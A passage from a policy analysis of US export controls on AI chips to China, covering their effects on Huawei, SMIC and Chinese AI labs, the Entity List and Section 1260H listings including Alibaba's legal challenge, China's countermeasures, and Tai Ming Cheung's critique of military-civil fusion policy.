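McGuire and Feith both argue from such numbers that the controls are working. They worked on technology policy in the administrations that imposed and maintained the controls, so they have a stake in the answer, but McGuire's forecast has held up fairly well. He underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025, which was McGuire's high case. His conclusion about Huawei's share still held because Nvidia's output also grew and its chips improved faster.

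The controls have done less well against their original aims. Gregory Allen of CSIS identified three: to deny China the best chips, to stop it making its own, and to stop it building the machines to make them. China has still obtained many of the best chips. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s through 2025, or a third of China's total AI computing power, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China also makes its own AI chips, though they are not competitive. The controls have come closest to achieving the third aim, but only in lithography.

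The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese companies a protected market. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The AP's story, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), describes Huawei and other local firms overtaking Nvidia. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). According to Tech Policy Press, Chinese companies that once preferred American chips increasingly design their products for domestic ones, and this habit could last.

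CSIS goes further and calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative". Its evidence predates spring 2025 and is strongest for products that only have to be good enough. Huawei's Pura 70 phones contained 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones, and China's share of the world memory chip market rose from almost nothing to 5% in five years. CSIS also cites record-breaking transistors from Peking University, but a laboratory device is little guide to mass production, where China is weakest.

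CSIS also warns that lost Chinese sales leave American companies with less money for research. McGuire says Nvidia once earned 20–25% of its revenue in China but can barely meet American demand. With so many other buyers, Nvidia has not had to slow down. CSIS's argument would be stronger if demand for AI chips fell, or for equipment makers with fewer customers to replace the Chinese ones.

Some critics of the chip bans would keep the controls on chipmaking equipment. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, supports the equipment controls but argues that blanket bans on chips hasten China's rise. Much of the evidence fits that distinction, since the equipment controls hold back SMIC while the chip bans send customers to Huawei. But selling chips to China would give it more computing power immediately. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China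 more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable restrictions, and that its pursuit of self-reliance in chips began before the controls. This is a good reason to doubt that the controls created the drive, but it doesn't show whether they sped it up. The Big Fund grew by about 47% between its first and second rounds and by 69% between its second and third, which suggests some acceleration, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend.

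If Huawei had kept its access to TSMC, it would probably still be ordering its chips there. China would then have more and better AI chips, while SMIC would have less practice making them and fewer customers. On this reasoning, the controls have both reduced China's computing power and increased its manufacturing independence. So far the reduction in computing power looks like much the larger effect.

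The spur to self-reliance may be harder to reverse than the slowdown. The Chinese government had already begun to favour domestic chips when the United States allowed sales of the H200, and it continued to do so afterwards. This complicates the recommendation in Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) to sell American chips to China to preserve American leadership. In Graylin and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin thinks the controls impose real costs but that adaptation is now "institutionalized", so further tightening will achieve less.

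### The Cold War comparison

The United States has tried long-term technology denial before. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, and they obtained much Western technology through espionage and smuggling, but their industry fell further behind. It is hard to say how much CoCom contributed to this, since Soviet factories struggled to make even domestic designs reliably and in quantity.

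CSIS rejects the Cold War analogy. The goods that mattered then were usually large and slow to change, whereas chips are tiny and easy to hide. The Soviet Union bought little from the United States except grain, while Chinese and Western supply chains are deeply entangled. China is also far more innovative than the Soviet Union was. Cheung likewise noted in 2022 that the economic and technological gap between the United States and China was much narrower than the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union had been.

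These objections apply more to chips than to the machines that make them. CSIS itself says controls can work on chipmaking equipment because it is made in small numbers, heavy, and hard to install and maintain. In these respects, an EUV machine is much more like a Cold War aircraft engine than a smuggled processor. But CoCom operated by agreement among allies, and Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China tools, components and servicing.

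Cheung expected decoupling to be only the "opening gambit". Each country would then look for partners and build its own technological order. He thought the United States had the advantage because it had built the existing order, but that China had a chance in new fields, including AI. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but it can't meet demand at home, which limits what it can offer abroad.

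### Who builds China's AI models

The top-down model fits China's chip industry much better than its AI industry. Private companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu build leading models, and DeepSeek started as a private company too. Heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing their models openly. Local governments help with office space, some computing power and introductions to officials, but companies largely decide what to build. This arrangement is closer to steered interdependence than to SAMI.

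The state is getting more involved in AI companies, though. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, and central and local governments want shares in other start-ups. Companies that plan to do business abroad often resist, because state ownership can deter foreign customers. Graylin also notes press reports from July 2026 that the authorities were considering limits on exports of advanced models.

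By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones, and Loke gives a similar estimate. That gap is far smaller than the four-year gap in chips, partly because Chinese labs don't depend on Chinese chips for their most demanding work. Graylin reports that they still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. They use domestic chips more for running finished models. Exceptions include a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that the company trained on Ascend chips.

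Strong Chinese models are therefore poor evidence that China has become self-reliant in hardware, but they do show that the controls have left Chinese developers with enough computing power to stay close to their American rivals. The remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts the offshore data centres that supply much of that power. If the gap between Chinese and American models widens once the rule takes full effect, that will indicate how much Chinese AI still depended on American chips.

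## Why does the United States list Chinese firms, and what does Cheung think it should do instead?

The chip thresholds apply to every buyer in China. The United States also restricts individual companies by name, often citing military-civil fusion. The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what a company can buy from suppliers under US rules, while the Pentagon's Section 1260H list limits what it can sell to the Pentagon.

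### How a company gets onto each list

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can list foreign organizations that it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Each entry specifies which goods need a licence and how strictly officials will judge applications.

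The chipmaker SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020. The Commerce Department argued that the partly state-owned company was "supporting China's military modernization efforts". In a May 2021 ChinaFile exchange that included Kania and Cheung, the analyst Emily Weinstein cited the listing as an example of how fusion had entered US policy. The department set a presumption of denial only for items uniquely needed to make chips of the 10-nanometre generation or smaller, and reviewed other applications case by case. Much chipmaking equipment can produce both older and newer generations, so SMIC could still seek licences for it. The controls of October 2022 narrowed this gap by restricting advanced chip production across China.

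Section 1260H of the defence authorization act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The list includes "military-civil fusion contributors", and a company can count as one if it is affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, including through joint research. That ministry regulates much of civilian industry, so the category can cover companies that make no weapons. SMIC has also been on this list since 2021.

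For years, a Section 1260H listing mainly harmed a company's reputation, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026). A listing doesn't freeze a company's assets or block exports to it, but Congress has since added procurement bans. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies or entities they control. From 30 June 2027, it will also be unable to buy their products through contractors and subcontractors. A listed company's memory chips or cloud software could then disqualify another firm's product. Geopolitechs expects many multinationals to go further than the law requires and find other suppliers.

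### The listings of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Commerce Department added Chinese research institutes, chip companies and biotechnology firms to the Entity List. One was Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, which allegedly developed high-performance AI chips for the Chinese military and sent components to Russian defence contractors. These allegations appear in *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tougher restrictions.

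The Affiliates Rule, which would apply these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, is still suspended. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027.

The Pentagon updated the Section 1260H list on 8 June 2026, adding Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (Stan, 2026) reports that the list now contains 188 companies. The Pentagon had released the update in February but withdrew it before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (FDD, 2026). The delay suggests that diplomacy affected the timing.

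The United States said it listed Alibaba and Baidu because of their connections to China's industry ministry and to the body that manages its state-owned companies. The White House had made a more serious accusation in November 2025, that Alibaba helped the Chinese military find weaknesses in US computer networks. Institutional connections are much easier to prove than that kind of help, but they are weaker evidence of what a company does for the military.

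Alibaba sued the Pentagon later in June. It told the state-run Global Times that it was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). The drug services company WuXi AppTec had filed a similar suit on 11 June.

Alibaba has won a ruling on a related law, though not on the listing itself. The law barred the Pentagon from working with any company whose lobbyists also represented a listed firm, and all of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped the company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). A federal judge granted Alibaba temporary relief in July. In October she ruled that the government could not deny companies Pentagon contracts simply because they shared lobbyists with Alibaba, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026).

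### China's countermeasures

China responded to the June update two weeks later. Its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to ten US organizations, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ban also covers anyone in a third country who passes on such items from China. The finance ministry told government bodies to stop buying goods made by 46 US companies, but exempted goods made by American-owned businesses in China.

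Geopolitechs calls the response largely symbolic. Most of the 46 companies are defence contractors, and the United States has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, so they had little to lose. But China had not used procurement bans against American companies before, and it could extend them to firms that do sell to its government. The measure closely mirrors the Pentagon's ban on buying from listed companies.

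Both governments also use the lists to bargain. On the day the US Affiliates Rule would have returned, China agreed to keep some of its own measures on hold for two more months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describe restrictions from April 2025, so this suspension does not include the countermeasures of June 2026. If a listing depends on evidence that a company helps the Chinese military, a trade truce is an odd reason to relax it. Relaxing it makes more sense if officials also value the restrictions for what they can get in exchange.

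### Cheung's criticism

Cheung's objections concern an earlier round of US policy. The first Trump administration made military-civil fusion central to its warnings about China. A 2020 State Department document, *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, described the goal of fusion as giving China the world's most technologically advanced military. It quoted Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warning of "enormous risk" even where the Chinese Communist Party promised that a technology would have only peaceful uses.

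In *Innovate to Dominate*, Cheung says military-civil fusion had become a "boogeyman" representing everything threatening about the Chinese party-state. He compares the broad US response to "wielding a sledgehammer to fix an errant nail", according to The China Project. His reasons, given in the ChinaFile exchange, were that Chinese leaders had begun to think seriously about the strategy only around 2016 or 2017, so it was still at an early stage and well behind its American counterpart. In a later brief, Cheung called fusion a "daunting challenge" for China because the military and civilian sectors had been separate for so long.

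Cheung considers lists "a useful but reactive and limited defense". Chinese organizations are good at hiding their identity and finding other routes to foreign technology, so US officials are usually responding to a connection that already exists. The China Project adds that US pressure has led China to conceal its military-civil fusion work since 2019. If so, each round of listings may make the evidence for the next one harder to find. The Affiliates Rule was meant to curb evasion, and its long suspension suggests that doing so is politically difficult.

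The "sledgehammer" remark predates the AI chip controls, but Cheung spoke publicly soon after they began. IGCC's *Book Launch—Innovate to Dominate* (2022) announced an event at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments on 19 October, and NTD published a notice of a talk at CSIS on 29 November. Neither host appears to have published a transcript, and Cheung does not seem to have published a detailed judgement of the chip controls since.

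Cheung thought fusion could grow stronger. In July 2022 he wrote that China hoped to match the American system within about a decade, and that its prospects were "positive" because Xi was so committed. He thought the United States should improve its own system and also "find ways to undermine the Chinese effort", which leaves room for restrictions if they are better targeted.

### How large is China's techno-security state?

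Cheung's estimates of the techno-security state's size support his warning against exaggeration, but there are two different figures. In the *Book Talk* interview, he put it at less than 10% of China's GDP. That figure covers state funding, financial investment, the defence industry and entire industries that do both civilian and military work, such as aviation, shipbuilding and space.

The China Project's review puts the finances behind the techno-security state at 3.5% of GDP for China and about 6% for the United States. It does not list what these figures include, but they appear to cover a narrower category than the interview's 10% for China, so the two Chinese estimates are compatible. Comparing that 10% with the American 6% would wrongly make China's effort look larger, when the like-for-like figures show it is smaller. At 2022 exchange rates, the narrower figures come to very roughly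 $0.6 trillion for China and $1.5 trillion for the United States. Lower Chinese costs would reduce the gap in what that money buys.

Cheung concludes from the interview figure that more than 90% of the Chinese economy poses no threat to the outside world. This helps correct the idea that every Chinese company works for the army, but it does not settle cases such as Alibaba's. Most of Alibaba's business would fall in the commercial 90%, but fusion is meant to let the military draw on that part of the economy, so a company can be almost entirely commercial and still provide the army with something important.

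### What Cheung would do instead

Most of Cheung's recommendations are about repairing the American system. In the July 2022 brief, he starts with defence acquisition, which is how the Pentagon buys technology. Its rigid rules favour long-standing contractors and isolate the Pentagon from many of the most innovative companies, so reform would let the Pentagon use more of what the American economy already produces.

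The brief gives little detail, but other contributors to the ChinaFile exchange are more specific. Anja Manuel and Leo Carter want faster purchasing and prototyping, because start-ups often run out of money between developing a product and winning a Pentagon programme. They cite a proposal by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, to quadruple contracts with early-stage technology companies over five years.

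Cheung wants the US government to renew its partnership with business to counter the security establishment's long-term loss of influence over innovation. The security establishment was once the biggest source of money for research and development, which gave it a strong say in what people invented. Cheung accepts that relying on civilian technology saves money and gives the military access to more ideas, but he warns that the state could become "a follower rather than a leader". He thinks the state should pay for defence work that companies are unwilling or unable to do themselves. His warning applies well to AI, since private companies build the leading models, although he was writing about technology in general.

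He also wants closer work with allies, because the American share of global research spending is shrinking and no country can easily keep up in every important field. He expects institutions used to techno-nationalist primacy to resist strongly.

Cheung wants better coordination across government to replace a process he calls "ad hoc and underdeveloped". The withdrawn Section 1260H update is a good example of the problem, since the Pentagon released a security measure that interfered with the president's diplomacy.

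In the interview, Cheung said the two countries must work out where they will compete and where they have common interests. This follows from his view that most of the Chinese economy is harmless and that hostile rhetoric, a political weakness he sees on both sides, makes common ground harder to find. He admitted this was "easier said than done" and did not say which technologies belong in which category. Sorting them is the hardest part for AI, because the same chip can train a medical model or help to simulate a weapon.

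These reforms would take years, and they would not help a licensing officer decide whether to let SMIC buy a particular machine. They are a reason not to rely on lists alone, but they cannot replace the lists. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai come closer to an alternative in the ChinaFile exchange, where they propose making Chinese companies disclose their military ties and offering better access to the US market to those that stay out of military-civil fusion. This would give private companies a reason to resist the state, whereas a blanket policy treats them all as suspects. But the United States would have to trust disclosures that the Chinese government could influence.

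### The case for wider restrictions

FDD, by contrast, sees the limits of lists as a reason for the government to do more. In FDD's brief on the June update, Jack Burnham and Daniel Swift argue that a Section 1260H listing is only a warning, and that without further action China and American investors "will read restraint as permission". They want the Commerce Department to investigate whether companies such as Unitree belong on the Entity List, and communications regulators to consider restricting the sensor maker RoboSense. They also want the government to advise stock index providers about the risks of including listed companies.

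Their argument addresses a weakness in Cheung's position. If fusion is at an early stage, now may be the best time to obstruct it, before the connections between companies and the army become routine. Cheung's point that lists are reactive could equally support listing companies sooner. But earlier listing means acting on less evidence, and the Alibaba case shows that companies will challenge it in court.

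The two sides also agree on more than their language suggests. In September 2025 FDD called for controls on chipmaking equipment and American investment in China, along with more money for US science agencies and help for smaller companies. ITIF, which opposes blanket chip bans, also supports the equipment controls. The two sides disagree mainly over how many Chinese companies to restrict and how much proof to require first.

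### Does military use of commercial AI undermine Cheung's claim?

Evidence since 2022 does suggest that the Chinese military is using more technology from commercial AI and robotics companies. The examples in FDD's 2026 brief vary in strength:

- Unitree acknowledged in a March 2026 stock exchange filing that it had received funding from sources connected to the military. This is the firmest example, because it comes from the company itself.
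- RoboSense "likely" supplies sensors for the robotic "wolves" that the army has used in landing exercises. FDD presents this as a probability.
- The military has run DeepSeek's AI model in its hospital network, which shows that it has adopted commercial AI but not that it uses this model in weapons.
- China has sought more computing power for units working on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games. This is the most serious military use of the four, but FDD does not connect it to a particular commercial supplier.

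The government's ambition has not faded either. China's five-year plan of March 2026 calls for combining high-tech manufacturing with new combat capabilities.

The newer cases do not show that Cheung was wrong about 2022. He was describing how far Chinese institutions had merged, and a handful of examples chosen to support wider restrictions cannot show how common such connections are now. In 2021 Kania and Laskai thought only a limited proportion of China's high-tech companies openly supported the military, but they expected the number to grow. The newer cases fit both that forecast and Cheung's, but they make "early stage" a poor basis for policy in 2026, at least in robotics and AI.

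Institutional barriers also do less to limit the military risk from AI. The barriers Cheung identified may slow joint development while doing little to stop the army from adopting finished software. The army needs security clearances, shared standards and people who can work in both systems to develop a new missile sensor with a civilian company, but it needs only a copy of an open AI model and computers to run it on. Listing the developer would not stop the army either, since anyone can copy an open model. Restrictions on computing hardware have a better chance of limiting what the army can do with the model.
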